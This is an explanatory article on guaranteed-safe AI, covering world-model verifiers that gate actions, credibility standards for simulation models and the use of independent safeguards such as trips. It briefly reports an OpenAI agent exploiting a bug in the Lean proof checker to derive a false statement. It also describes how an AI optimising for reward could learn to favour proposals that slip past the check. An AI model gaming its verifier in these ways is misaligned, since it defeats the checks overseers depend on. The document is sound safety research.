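# Limiting a World Model's Influence on Decisions with Independent Safeguards

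## World models, safety proofs and the problem of relying on one model

A world model is a mathematical description of how actions change an environment. Given the current state and a proposed action, it predicts what will happen next. Engineers write some world models by hand from known physical laws and train others on data. They use these models when trying an action would be too slow, expensive or dangerous.

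*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee that its behaviour is safe. The guarantee depends on a world model, because showing that an action is safe requires predicting its consequences. If the model is wrong, the guarantee can be wrong too. A developer who doubts the model must therefore either improve it or make the system's safety depend less on it.

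### A physical model and a learned one

Intensive care offers a good example of a model built from physical knowledge. Some medical devices read a patient's blood pressure and automatically adjust a drug infusion. Before anyone connects such a device to a person, its developers can test it on a simulated patient, a set of equations that predicts blood pressure from the infusion rate. Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019) reviewed this practice for the US Food and Drug Administration in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*. One group in their review tested a controller on 100 versions of a simulated patient with low blood volume, each with different settings for the heart and circulation. The reviewers also found that research groups often adapted an older patient model for a new purpose but rarely produced evidence that the altered version still behaved like a human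 body.

Nobody can write down equations for what a pedestrian at the kerb will do next, so developers of a self-driving car can train a model on recorded traffic to predict it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such a car's world model to combine learned parts of this kind with parts that experts write. But many machine-learning methods give confident wrong answers in situations unlike their training data, and even a model with good average accuracy can be unsafe. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that errors can enter at many points, from the sensor readings to the model's memory of past states, and lead to unsafe decisions.

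### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI, in the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues gave, has three parts besides the AI system itself:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

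The guarantee may be a formal proof that a violation never occurs, or a sound upper bound on its probability. Testing alone does not qualify, no matter how extensive.

Their appendix formalizes this by defining a world model as a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. For each state in $S$ and each action in $A$, it gives a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe next (in $O$) and what state the world will be in. It gives a set rather than a single distribution so that it can also represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A specification $\psi$ takes a world model and a policy $\pi$, which is the AI system's rule for choosing actions, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible range. The formula takes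 the policy and the model as inputs, but not the actual world.

The scheme is attractive because nobody needs to understand the AI system. It can be an opaque neural network of unknown reliability, as long as the verifier can establish that its behaviour, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. People have to understand and trust the world model instead, which may be easier. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are shorter than a program that plays it well.

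ARIA, a British government research agency, built a funding programme on this idea in 2024. It planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the money would instead go into tools for formal modelling and verification, applied first to cybersecurity. The research problem persists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among the field's research directions and adds that they "remain challenging to construct".

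### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose an AI system runs a reactor in a chemical plant. The safety specification requires that the pressure in the reactor never exceed 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The world model is a set of equations for how fast the ingredients react, how much heat they give off and how much heat the cooling water carries away. The plant's chemists fitted the equations to data from laboratory runs.

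The AI system proposes starting the cooling later than usual, which would let the mixture peak at 205 °C and finish sooner. The proposal goes to the verifier instead of the valves, and the verifier looks for a proof that the pressure will stay within the limit.

Such a proof cannot check every possible course of events one at a time. Instead, as Kang and Kim (2026) describe in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, the prover usually finds an invariant, which is a property that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. The invariant for the reactor might be "temperature below 210 °C and pressure below 300 psi". The verifier checks from the equations that if this holds at one moment, and the plant follows the proposed cooling schedule, it still holds at the next. By induction, it then holds for the whole batch.

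If the verifier finds a proof, the command goes to the valves. If it doesn't, the command is blocked and the AI system has to propose something else. A check that can block an action is called a gate, and a check based on a world model's predictions is called a world-model check. Instead of checking actions one at a time, a developer can prove a whole policy safe in advance, but that proof is also about the model's equations.

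### A sound proof about the wrong reactor

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, had a reactor much like this one, though no AI ran it and nobody had proved anything about it. The company used it to make a petrol additive from ingredients that included sodium metal. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners had developed the recipe in about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel. He reported no extreme release of heat, and no test had gone above 193 °C.

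On 19 December 2007, during the 175th production batch, the cooling most likely failed. The reactor burst, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. Investigators later ran the recipe in sealed test cells and saw two reactions. The one T2 intended began at about 177 °C. Above 198.9 °C, less than six degrees beyond the hottest laboratory test, the sodium also began to react with the solvent. The pressure then rose at about 32,000 psi per minute and burst the test cells.

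The imaginary verifier would not have prevented the explosion in that plant if its world model had been fitted to the 110 laboratory batches. Those data showed only one reaction, so the model's equations would have contained only one. Under those equations a peak of 205 °C is harmless and the invariant holds, so the verifier would have accepted a valid proof, the gate would have opened, and the vessel would have exploded. Rechecking the proof would not have helped, because the proof was correct for the model, which left out the reaction between sodium and the solvent.

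Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not itself establish: the verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the logical theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the system proved safe must match the one deployed. Verifiers do have bugs. Developers recently fixed several in the trusted core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a false statement in two separate ways. More checking can reduce this risk, for instance by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. But no proof checker can find a reaction that is missing from the model of a reactor, so somebody has to examine the reactor itself.

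Some recent work tries to shrink the gap by making the world model an exact program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that once developers declare an environment's rules symbolically and verify that the program reproduces them, the only remaining errors are in the specification and in perception. This helps where people make the rules, as in a game, but it helps less in a chemical plant, where the declared rules may not match how the plant behaves.

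### How far the definition allows for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, and the definition addresses it in two ways. First, a developer may use a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over many. Second, the world model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate it, allowing for more than will really happen. For the reactor, that could mean proving the pressure limit for every rate of heating up to double the measured one. The verifier will then reject some safe actions. The margin helps only if it covers what really happens, and a margin that chemists base on the one reaction they know about may be far too narrow for a second, more violent one.

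They also give a simple calculation for including doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification over $n$ steps. Then it should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 90% if $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand and about 37% if it is one in a thousand, so even a small doubt about the model can greatly weaken the guarantee. The proof does not supply $\epsilon$, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the model. At T2, the laboratory evidence stopped just short of the temperature that mattered.

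Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs. This seems right, but the fact that nobody can avoid assumptions doesn't mean that all of the protection has to rest on the same ones.

### Two responses to a doubtful model

Engineers use established terms to discuss how far to trust a simulation. Verification means showing that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with real-world data to find out whether those were the right equations to solve. Credibility is the trust in the model's predictions that this evidence justifies for a given context of use, which is the model's stated role and scope in answering a particular question.

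In guaranteed-safe AI, verification means checking an AI system against a world model, while in simulation it means checking a computer program against its equations. Neither involves measuring the world, but validation does. A model is also credible only for particular uses. A model of the T2 recipe might have predicted the laboratory batches very well and deserved trust for questions about temperatures up to 193 °C, but that would not justify trusting it at 205 °C, the temperature the imaginary AI system asked about.

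One response to a doubtful model is to verify it more thoroughly. At T2, that would have meant heating the test vessel further or paying more attention to the production runs, since the fifth full-scale batch had already run out of control. For learned models, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training them in a form that allows formal analysis and makes the error between the model and its simplified abstraction measurable.

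The other response is to rely less on the model. The T2 reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and vents the vessel, which employees said was set at 400 psi. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that no relief device with that setting, whatever its size, was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have vented the vessel during the first reaction and prevented the second. Such a disk is a safeguard, which here means anything other than the world-model check that can prevent or limit the harm. It responds to the pressure in the vessel whether or not a model predicted it, but it can still fail to protect the vessel if it is set too high.

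Under ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for computer models of medical devices, the credibility a model needs depends partly on how much the model influences the decision (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021, *In silico trials*). A developer who cannot supply more evidence for a model can therefore try to reduce its influence.

Limiting the world model's influence is harder in guaranteed-safe AI, because the system permits each action on the basis of a proof that it is safe according to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend further layers of defence, including run-time monitoring and a trustworthy backup system. But if those layers never intervene when the proof succeeds, or fail for the same reason that the model was wrong, a mistaken approval based on the model is still enough by itself to cause harm. Can a system that approves actions by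 such proofs be built so that a mistaken approval is not enough?

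## What model influence means in simulation standards

The idea of relying less on a doubtful model comes from medical-device engineering. In 2010 ASME set up the committee that wrote V&V 40, and it published the standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation*, in November 2018. Other standards already covered how to verify and validate a model. The committee explained in its slides, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, that the new standard would help engineers decide how much of this work a particular use requires. The amount depends on both the model's influence and the harm a wrong decision would do.

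### From a question to a risk rating

The procedure starts with a question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help settle. In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance for device makers based on V&V 40. Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, presented it in a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), using the example of a metal implant that might crack under repeated loads. A model can help answer whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load engineers expect, which is a more precise question than whether the implant is safe.

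Next, the developer writes down the context of use. This covers what the model represents, which of its outputs matter, how they will help answer the question, and whether other information will help too. For the implant, the developer might combine the model's predictions with tests in which technicians repeatedly load real implants.

The developer then rates the model's influence, meaning how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. The influence might be low if animal tests also bear on the question, and high if the simulation is the only source of information. No formula sets the rating. The developer proposes it, gives reasons, and can discuss it with the regulator.

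The same model can have a different influence in each of its uses. Parvinian and colleagues compare two ways of using a simulated patient to build a device that infuses drugs automatically. Engineers can use the simulation to tune a simple controller before installing it, or they can put the model inside the controller, which then uses it to forecast the patient's response and choose the dose. Parvinian and colleagues suggest that the second use may need stronger validation because the model directly affects what the patient receives. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review, makes a similar distinction for artificial heart valves. A simulation might fully replace laboratory tests of how well blood flows through a valve, but developers would combine simulation with experiments to judge whether the valve causes clots.

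Other evidence reduces a model's influence only if it could show that the model is wrong. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), a worked example of the standard, concerns the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee that comes in several sizes. A model identifies the worst-case size for fatigue testing, and a physical test follows. If engineers test only that size, a pass is good evidence about that tray's strength, but it does little to check the model's choice because it cannot reveal that another size is weaker.

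Decision consequence is the significance of the harm from a wrong answer. In the FDA's webinar, Pathmanathan placed minor inconvenience to a patient at the low end and serious injury or death at the high end, and recommended that manufacturers consider both the severity and probability of a harm. The harm need not be medical. Parvinian and colleagues mention researchers who use a model to choose their next experiment. The model may completely determine the choice, but a bad choice wastes only time and money.

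Model risk combines influence and consequence. V&V 40 presents these as the two axes of a grid, and the risk rises as either increases. The name is slightly misleading, because model risk is the possibility that using the model for a particular decision will lead to harm, rather than a property of the model itself. An excellent model can therefore carry more risk than a crude one if it has more influence on a decision with more serious consequences.

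### Drug A and Drug B

V&V 40 was written for physics-based models, and the FDA's 2023 guidance excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. In January 2025 the agency published a draft for comment, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which applies the same ideas to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The draft works through two hypothetical cases.

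Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company running a new trial wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those at low risk home. The FDA would probably rate the model's influence high because nothing else will determine who stays. It also rates the consequence high because a misclassified participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

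Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in vials holding several doses. A manufacturer wants an AI system to examine images of every vial and detect wrong fill levels. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials. The FDA counts this measurement as a reason to rate the AI's influence low, and it rates the model risk medium.

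The sample measurement could contradict the model because it measures the volume directly, without using the AI's output. How much it protects patients depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the AI misses every underfilled vial and technicians measure ten vials chosen at random from a large batch. If a jammed filling machine has underfilled one vial in five, the chance that the sample includes at least one underfilled vial is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If only one vial in a thousand is underfilled, the chance is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%.

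The low rating therefore makes sense for the decision to release a batch, where the sample would probably expose a widespread fault. It makes less sense for an isolated bad vial, because only the AI checks that vial's volume unless the vial happens to be in the sample. A developer who claims low influence should state how much other evidence there is and which errors it could reveal.

### Credibility goals and the judgement of adequacy

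After rating the model risk, the developer decides how good the evidence for the model has to be. V&V 40 divides this task into 13 credibility factors, and the developer sets a goal for each one, ideally before collecting any data. Some factors concern the software and the numerical solution, others concern the comparison with real-world data, and two concern the relevance of that comparison to the context of use.

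Developers set each goal with the help of a gradation, which is a scale of increasing rigour. The committee's slides give an early version of the scale for comparing a model's output with an experiment. The lowest level is a visual comparison of the two results, and the second is a calculation of the difference between them. The third level includes the uncertainty in either the model or the experiment, and the highest includes the uncertainty in both. Another scale covers the number of physical samples in the experiment, from one to enough for statistical conclusions. A developer who has rated the model risk medium could use that rating to justify a goal in the middle of the scale.

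The FDA's draft on AI follows the same principle without prescribing a scale. The agency expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones. It may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for details ranging from the training data to how the developer estimated uncertainty, and may then request more. Because a higher risk rating means more to prove, developers have a reason to argue for a lower one.

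After the tests, someone must judge whether the model is credible enough for its context of use. The FDA's device guidance includes this judgement twice. Before the work starts, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends submitting the plan for comment at this point. Afterwards, the manufacturer explains whether the evidence is enough. This second judgement draws on all available evidence and requires clinical and engineering expertise, and meeting a list of goals does not automatically settle it.

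### When the evidence falls short

In its slides, the committee gives one option to a developer who cannot carry out a plan, which is to redefine the context of use. This changes the risk and therefore the amount of credibility required. Parvinian and colleagues write that, under the published standard, a developer who has not achieved the goals can change the context of use, change aspects of the model, or do more verification and validation.

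A context of use includes the model's role and its scope, so a developer can redefine it by changing either one. The developer can reduce the model's role by adding other evidence, as the manufacturer of Drug B does, or narrow the scope to questions that the model's validation covers. Narrowing the scope this way for the imaginary model of the T2 reactor would have ruled out any question about a peak of 205 °C, even if the model remained the only evidence about cooler batches.

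Pathmanathan also said in the FDA's webinar that if the results miss some of the planned goals, the manufacturer may still be able to explain why they are sufficient. One consideration is how close the predictions are to safety thresholds. Suppose a model of an implant is accurate only to within 15%, when the goal was 10%. The extra error is unlikely to matter if the model predicts a stress of one-tenth of what the metal can bear, but it could conceal a fracture if the prediction is nine-tenths.

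The FDA's draft on AI has the longest list. If the company or the agency finds that a model's credibility is not sufficient for its risk, there are five possible outcomes:

1. The company reduces the model's influence by adding other types of evidence.
2. It assesses the model more rigorously or adds more development data.
3. It establishes controls to mitigate the risk.
4. It changes the modelling approach.
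5. It concludes that the model's output is inadequate, and the context of use is rejected or revised.

The distinction between other evidence and controls matters for guaranteed-safe AI. In the Drug A trial, the company could ask doctors to assess each participant without seeing the AI's prediction, and send home only those whom both the doctors and the AI consider low-risk. The doctors' assessments would help decide who needs monitoring, which would reduce the AI's influence. The company could instead give everyone who goes home a monitor that alerts an ambulance crew. The monitor would not help decide who goes home, but it could limit the harm to someone who should have stayed.

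The FDA lists controls separately from lower influence and does not specify how a control should change either rating. In its Drug B example, however, it treats the batch samples as lowering influence and also calls them mitigations. This leaves open whether a safeguard that acts while a system is running lowers the influence of the model that approved the action.

All of these options let developers use a model that missed its original goals, so developers are tempted to adjust the description of the model's use until the existing evidence looks sufficient. Describing a smaller role for the model doesn't reduce its influence if the people making the decision still do whatever it recommends. For Drug A, a doctor's assessment would reduce the AI's influence only if the doctor could keep a participant in hospital against the AI's prediction and sometimes did so when there was good reason.

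### One bone plate in two roles

Surgeons use small titanium plates to hold broken ribs together. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) tested what V&V 40 requires when the same model of a plate has two different roles. Their model divides the plate into many small elements and calculates how it deforms in a standard laboratory test that bends it with rollers at four points.

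A plate that bends or breaks in a patient can cause injury or require another operation. Park and Lee rated this consequence medium for both roles, so that only the model's influence varied.

In one role, the manufacturer wants to lengthen a flat plate from 8 holes to 10 or 12, and the simulation is the only evidence about whether the longer plates perform as well. Park and Lee rated its influence high and the resulting risk high-medium. In the other role, the manufacturer wants to add plates that come already curved, and the decision relies mainly on laboratory tests in which technicians bend real curved plates. Park and Lee rated both the simulation's influence and the risk medium in this role.

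The two ratings led to different acceptance thresholds. For the curved plates, the simulation had to agree with the experiment to within 10%, and the comparison needed only the difference between the two results. For the longer plates, the threshold was 5%, and the comparison also had to include estimates of uncertainty. Park and Lee took both thresholds from the gradations in V&V 40.

They first checked the model against four flat plates with 8 holes. Its predictions for five mechanical properties differed from the measured averages by 2.2% to 4.7%, which met the stricter threshold. For two of the properties, however, the error was larger than their estimate of the uncertainty could explain, which suggests a flaw in the model or the comparison. The model then predicted that adding holes would change each property by less than 0.2%, but nobody tested this by bending real plates with 10 or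 12 holes.

Park and Lee had real specimens of the curved plates, five bent in each of two orientations. The model's largest error was about 7%, which met the 10% threshold for supplementing laboratory tests but would have failed the 5% threshold for serving as the only evidence. This is the study's clearest example of lower influence making a larger error acceptable.

The study does not measure how much work lower influence saves. V&V 40's gradations are hierarchical, so work that meets a higher goal also meets the lower ones, and Park and Lee chose to do everything at the level that the riskier role required. Both roles received the same credibility grades, and only their acceptance thresholds differed. Park and Lee say, however, that the curved plates on their own would have allowed lower grades for the work on uncertainty, which included 30 simulations with slightly varied metal stiffness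 and roller positions.

Even that saving would have depended on physical testing, because the model's influence was lower only while technicians bent ten real plates. Whether such tests are worth doing depends on how much they cost and how dangerous they are. Bending ten rib plates is easy, but running a chemical reactor to the edge of an explosion to reduce a model's influence would be dangerous. Developers often want a model because they can't safely try the action.

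Park and Lee defined the simulation's role for the longer plates as stand-alone evidence and did the more rigorous work that role required. They still concluded that real 10-hole and 12-hole plates would have to be tested before a simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence for such a design change. Their model had met its numerical threshold on a plate of a different length, and tests of the longer plates could still contradict it.

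### Why low influence does not cancel a severe consequence

Influence and consequence are separate ratings in the FDA's draft, and the agency tells companies to rate the consequence of the overall decision regardless of how they use the model. For Drug B, measuring ten vials from a batch makes a wrong release less likely, and the FDA gives credit for that in the influence rating. The measurement doesn't lower the consequence rating, because if a batch with the wrong volume gets past both the AI and the measurement, the patients who receive it are no better off for the check.

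Developers can easily count the same evidence twice when they rate a model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. In *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* (2023), Curreli and colleagues apply V&V 40 to a model that predicts how patients will respond to different doses of a new tuberculosis treatment. They rate the model's influence low because confirmatory clinical studies and other evidence will mainly determine the dose. They rate the consequence medium, partly because they expect a confirmatory experiment to detect a grossly unsuitable dose. The confirmatory work seems to lower both ratings. Their overall rating of medium-low may still be reasonable, since they also expect a slightly wrong dose to do little harm. But with a more dangerous treatment, the same reasoning could make a severe risk look moderate.

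The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines for drug regulators, adopted its own version of the procedure on 29 January 2026. The European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which came into effect on 23 July. The guideline defines influence as the intended weight of the model's results in the decision, considering the contribution of other data. Influence should generally be high if those results are the only support for a decision, but considerable other evidence can lower it to medium or low.

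Under the guideline, the consequence rating includes the likelihood that a wrong decision will cause harm, but not the likelihood that the decision is wrong. A developer therefore cannot justify a low consequence rating for a disaster by arguing that the model is rarely mistaken. The credibility evidence has to show how often the model is mistaken.

When influence and consequence have different ratings, the model risk under ICH M15 "may be driven by the most influential of the two items". The most natural reading is that the higher rating can determine the result. The developer has to justify the choice, so this is not a fixed rule. But it allows a stricter outcome than the FDA's example of Drug B, where low influence brought the risk down to medium despite a high consequence. The ratings in the worked cases show how the two factors have combined so far:

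| Case | What the decision relies on | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A (FDA) | The AI model alone | High | High | High |
| Drug B (FDA) | The AI model and measured samples | Low | High | Medium |
| Longer rib plates (Park and Lee) | The simulation alone | High | Medium | High-medium |
| Curved rib plates (Park and Lee) | Mainly laboratory tests | Medium | Medium | Medium |
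| Tuberculosis dose (Curreli and colleagues) | Mainly clinical studies | Low | Medium | Medium-low |

A world-model check that approves dangerous actions without any other evidence would be rated like Drug A, with high influence, high consequence and high risk. Adding other evidence until the check had little influence would lower the risk to medium if a regulator followed the Drug B example, but the risk could remain high under ICH M15. In both cases, the developer would still have to justify substantial trust in the world model.

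A calculation supports the stricter approach for catastrophes. Suppose two models make mistakes equally often, and each uncaught mistake kills 10,000 people with the first model and one person with the second. If other evidence catches 99 out of every 100 wrong answers from the first model and nobody checks the second, the first still causes 100 times as many expected deaths. For the expected deaths to be equal, the other evidence would have to miss only one wrong answer in 10,000.

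In the FDA's webinar, the high end of the consequence scale was serious injury or death, so an error that kills one patient may get the same top rating as an error that kills 10,000 people. This is adequate for a rib plate or a vial of medicine, where each failure harms few people. A developer of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe would need to set stricter requirements than "high" normally implies, both for the world model and for any other evidence used to catch its mistakes.

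## From weight in a decision to power over an action

The standards rate a model's influence on one deliberate decision. For example, engineers deciding whether a longer rib plate is strong enough gather evidence for weeks and weigh the simulation against the other evidence. In guaranteed-safe AI, nobody weighs the evidence for each action. A core feature of Dalrymple and colleagues' designs is that the verifier must approve every output of the AI system, and a busy system may produce thousands of outputs a year. The developer settles the model's role once, by writing a rule that lets any command through if the proof succeeds.

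### What changes when a model approves thousands of actions

Rare errors become likely over many decisions. A check that passes one dangerous action in 100 will probably stop any single one. But if an AI system proposes 100 dangerous actions over ten years, the chance that the check passes at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Errors can also repeat. A model that wrongly approves a late-cooling schedule for today's batch will approve it for tomorrow's too.

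In its draft on AI, the FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring a model that stays in service, as in drug manufacturing, because its performance can change as its inputs drift away from the training data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode if it fails verification at the end. Both precautions can eventually expose a bad model, but neither stops an action that the model has just wrongly approved.

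An action takes time, so something other than the verifier can stop it while it is under way. A cooling schedule may run for an hour while instruments measure the temperature and pressure. A trip, a device that shuts a process down when a reading passes a set limit, can end the batch long after the verifier has approved it.

### Does a trip lower the model's influence?

In the strict sense, an independent safeguard doesn't reduce the model's influence, because influence is the model's weight relative only to the other evidence for a decision. When the verifier approves the late cooling, the trip has contributed nothing to that decision, and the proof is still the only reason for sending the command. The FDA draft's list of outcomes fits this reading, since it lists added evidence and added controls separately.

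There is also a practical reason to be strict. A developer who installs a trip and then claims low influence may validate the model less, which leaves more mistakes for the trip to catch.

The argument for counting the trip anyway is that it can prevent the same harm as other evidence. Engineers rate a model because its wrong output can lead to a wrong decision, and that decision can lead to harm. Other evidence can keep the wrong output from leading to a wrong decision, and a trip can keep the wrong decision from causing harm. If both work equally often, a worker beside the reactor is equally safe with either.

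The answer also depends on which decision is meant. The trip provides no evidence for the decision to start the cooling late, but its test records are good evidence for the earlier decision to let the AI system run the plant at all. A regulator licensing the whole plant could reasonably conclude that the world model was only part of the case for the plant's safety.

Both readings are defensible, but it is safest to distinguish evidential weight from power over actions. Evidential weight is the model's share of the grounds for a decision, which V&V 40 calls influence. Power over actions is the extent to which a wrong approval leads to harm. At a reactor with a good trip (automatic shutdown system), the world model has all of the evidential weight but little power, because the trip limits the harm a wrong approval can cause. If a committee reads five other reports but always follows the model's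 recommendation, the model nominally has modest weight but has complete power over the action.

The important power here is the power to let harm happen. If the world-model check wrongly blocks an action, the plant loses some production. A developer can therefore let the model veto any action without giving it sole control over the decision, as long as its approval alone cannot cause the harm.

### How engineers rate software that controls rockets and weapons

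Some safety engineers already rate something close to power over actions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches, and its *AC 450.141-1* (2020) explains how applicants can rate their software. The rating combines the severity of a hazard with the software's degree of control over it. This resembles V&V 40's grid, with control in place of influence. Greater severity or control calls for more rigorous development and testing. The FAA's revised circular, *Computing System Safety* (2021), keeps this principle.

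MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, rates software by its degree of control. The top category is for software that controls potentially hazardous hardware when nothing else could detect a fault and intervene in time. Software belongs in the second category if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. The third category is for software whose commands another party must complete, with redundant, independent protections against every hazard. A trip therefore lowers the rating, even though it acts only after the software has issued its command.

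The FAA also accepts a method based on counting faults. Software is "zero fault tolerant" if a single fault in it could lead to harm, and "single fault tolerant" if harm would also require a second, independent fault. A world model that is the sole arbiter is comparable to zero fault tolerant software. The circular's sample requirements illustrate how to keep faults separate. The software must carry out an abort command from the ground at any time, and it must not use the flight safety system's memory or processor.

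*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes a similar practice in civil aviation, where developers may move a function from the most demanding level to the next level down if they can divide it into redundant, independent functions. The paper also explains that MIL-STD-882E avoids estimating the probability that software will fail and relies instead on the severity of the accident, the software's degree of control and the rigour of the safety work.

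That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to quantify a world model's errors. But a developer can't decide from categories alone whether to spend the next year improving the model or the trip. Rough numbers can help, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements.

### A measure of power over actions

The following working measure is this reference's own and does not come from any standard:

$$H = D \times m \times I$$

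$H$ is the number of harmful events a year. $D$ is the number of dangerous proposals a year, meaning actions that would cause the harm if nothing stopped them. The miss rate $m$ is the share of those proposals that the world-model check passes, and $I$ is the share of the passed proposals that end in harm. When $I = 1$, the model alone determines whether a dangerous proposal ends in harm.

Every safeguard other than the world-model check affects $I$, whether it works before the action, like an engineer's approval, or afterwards, like a trip. So $I$ measures power over actions, and a developer should not report it to a regulator as influence in V&V 40's sense.

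Suppose an AI system runs a chemical reactor. In this example, whose numbers are invented, it proposes several thousand changes to the cooling and the flow of ingredients each year, and 10 of them would burst the vessel. The world-model check misses one dangerous proposal in 100. With no other safeguard, $H = 10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.1$, or one burst vessel every ten years on average.

Engineers could add an independent trip that fails to stop one in 100 of the dangerous actions that reach it. This reduces $I$ to 0.01 and $H$ to 0.001. They could instead get the same $H$ without the trip by improving the model until the check misses only one dangerous proposal in 10,000.

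| Design | $m$ | $I$ | $H$ | Average time between bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model check alone | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Same check with an independent trip | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Better model, no trip | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Better model with an independent trip | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

Adding the trip reduces the model's influence, while using the better model adds to its credibility. Both bring the same safety, but it is much easier to demonstrate with the trip. A check that misses one dangerous proposal in 100 would get through 300 tests without an error only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean results are fairly good evidence of a lower miss rate. Equally good evidence of a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean results. Testing the original check and the trip to one in 100 each takes about 600 in total.

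Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule for redundant parts. If two parts fail independently, each at most $1/n$ of the time, both fail together at most $1/n^2$ of the time. Independence is essential because $I$ depends only on how the trip performs when the model is already wrong. A trip that stops 99% of dangerous actions in general may stop a far smaller share when the model is wrong.

The miss rate $m$ depends on the AI system's behaviour as well as on the model. If the system earns a higher reward for shorter batches and learns from which proposals pass the check, it may come to favour fast schedules in the conditions where the model is wrong. This would raise $m$ even though nobody had changed the model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect in safety specifications, where a stand-in for harm that works well in ordinary situations can fail once an AI system optimises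 against it.

The developer must also decide which harmful event to count. A blast wall lowers $H$ if the event is a death but not if it is a burst vessel, because the wall doesn't stop the vessel from bursting. $H$ also doesn't measure false vetoes, so a gate that blocked every action would reduce $H$ to zero even though the plant could not operate.

### Hidden influence

A developer can add several safeguards and still leave $I$ at 1 if the safeguards depend on the same world model that they are supposed to back up. The model's influence through these safeguards is easy to overlook on a diagram of the plant. Suppose, for example, that the reactor's world model leaves out the second T2 reaction, which begins above 198.9 °C.

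Suppose an engineer must approve each proposal after the verifier does. Her screen shows only the model's forecast, in which the temperature peaks at 205 °C and the pressure stays below 300 psi, so she has no reason to refuse. The proposal now needs two approvals before it reaches the valves, but $I$ is still 1 for this error. The FAA's fault-counting method classes software as "critical informational" if a fault in it could mislead an operator who has no ready way to recognise the error. The engineer would be more likely to catch the error if she could also see the records of earlier batches, especially any that had run unexpectedly hot.

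Developers can test whether such a review helps. The FDA's draft says that when a person is in the loop, the evaluation should cover the person and the AI together. At the reactor, developers could show engineers forecasts from a deliberately faulty model and count how many dangerous proposals the engineers stop.

A rule that only requires review leaves that number unknown. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports the FDA's position that an expert in a drug maker's quality unit must clear any AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. The article discusses how much review this requires, including a possible standard under which more reliable tools would need less. For a world model, such a standard could let $I$ rise as $m$ falls, which would cancel part of the benefit of improving the model.

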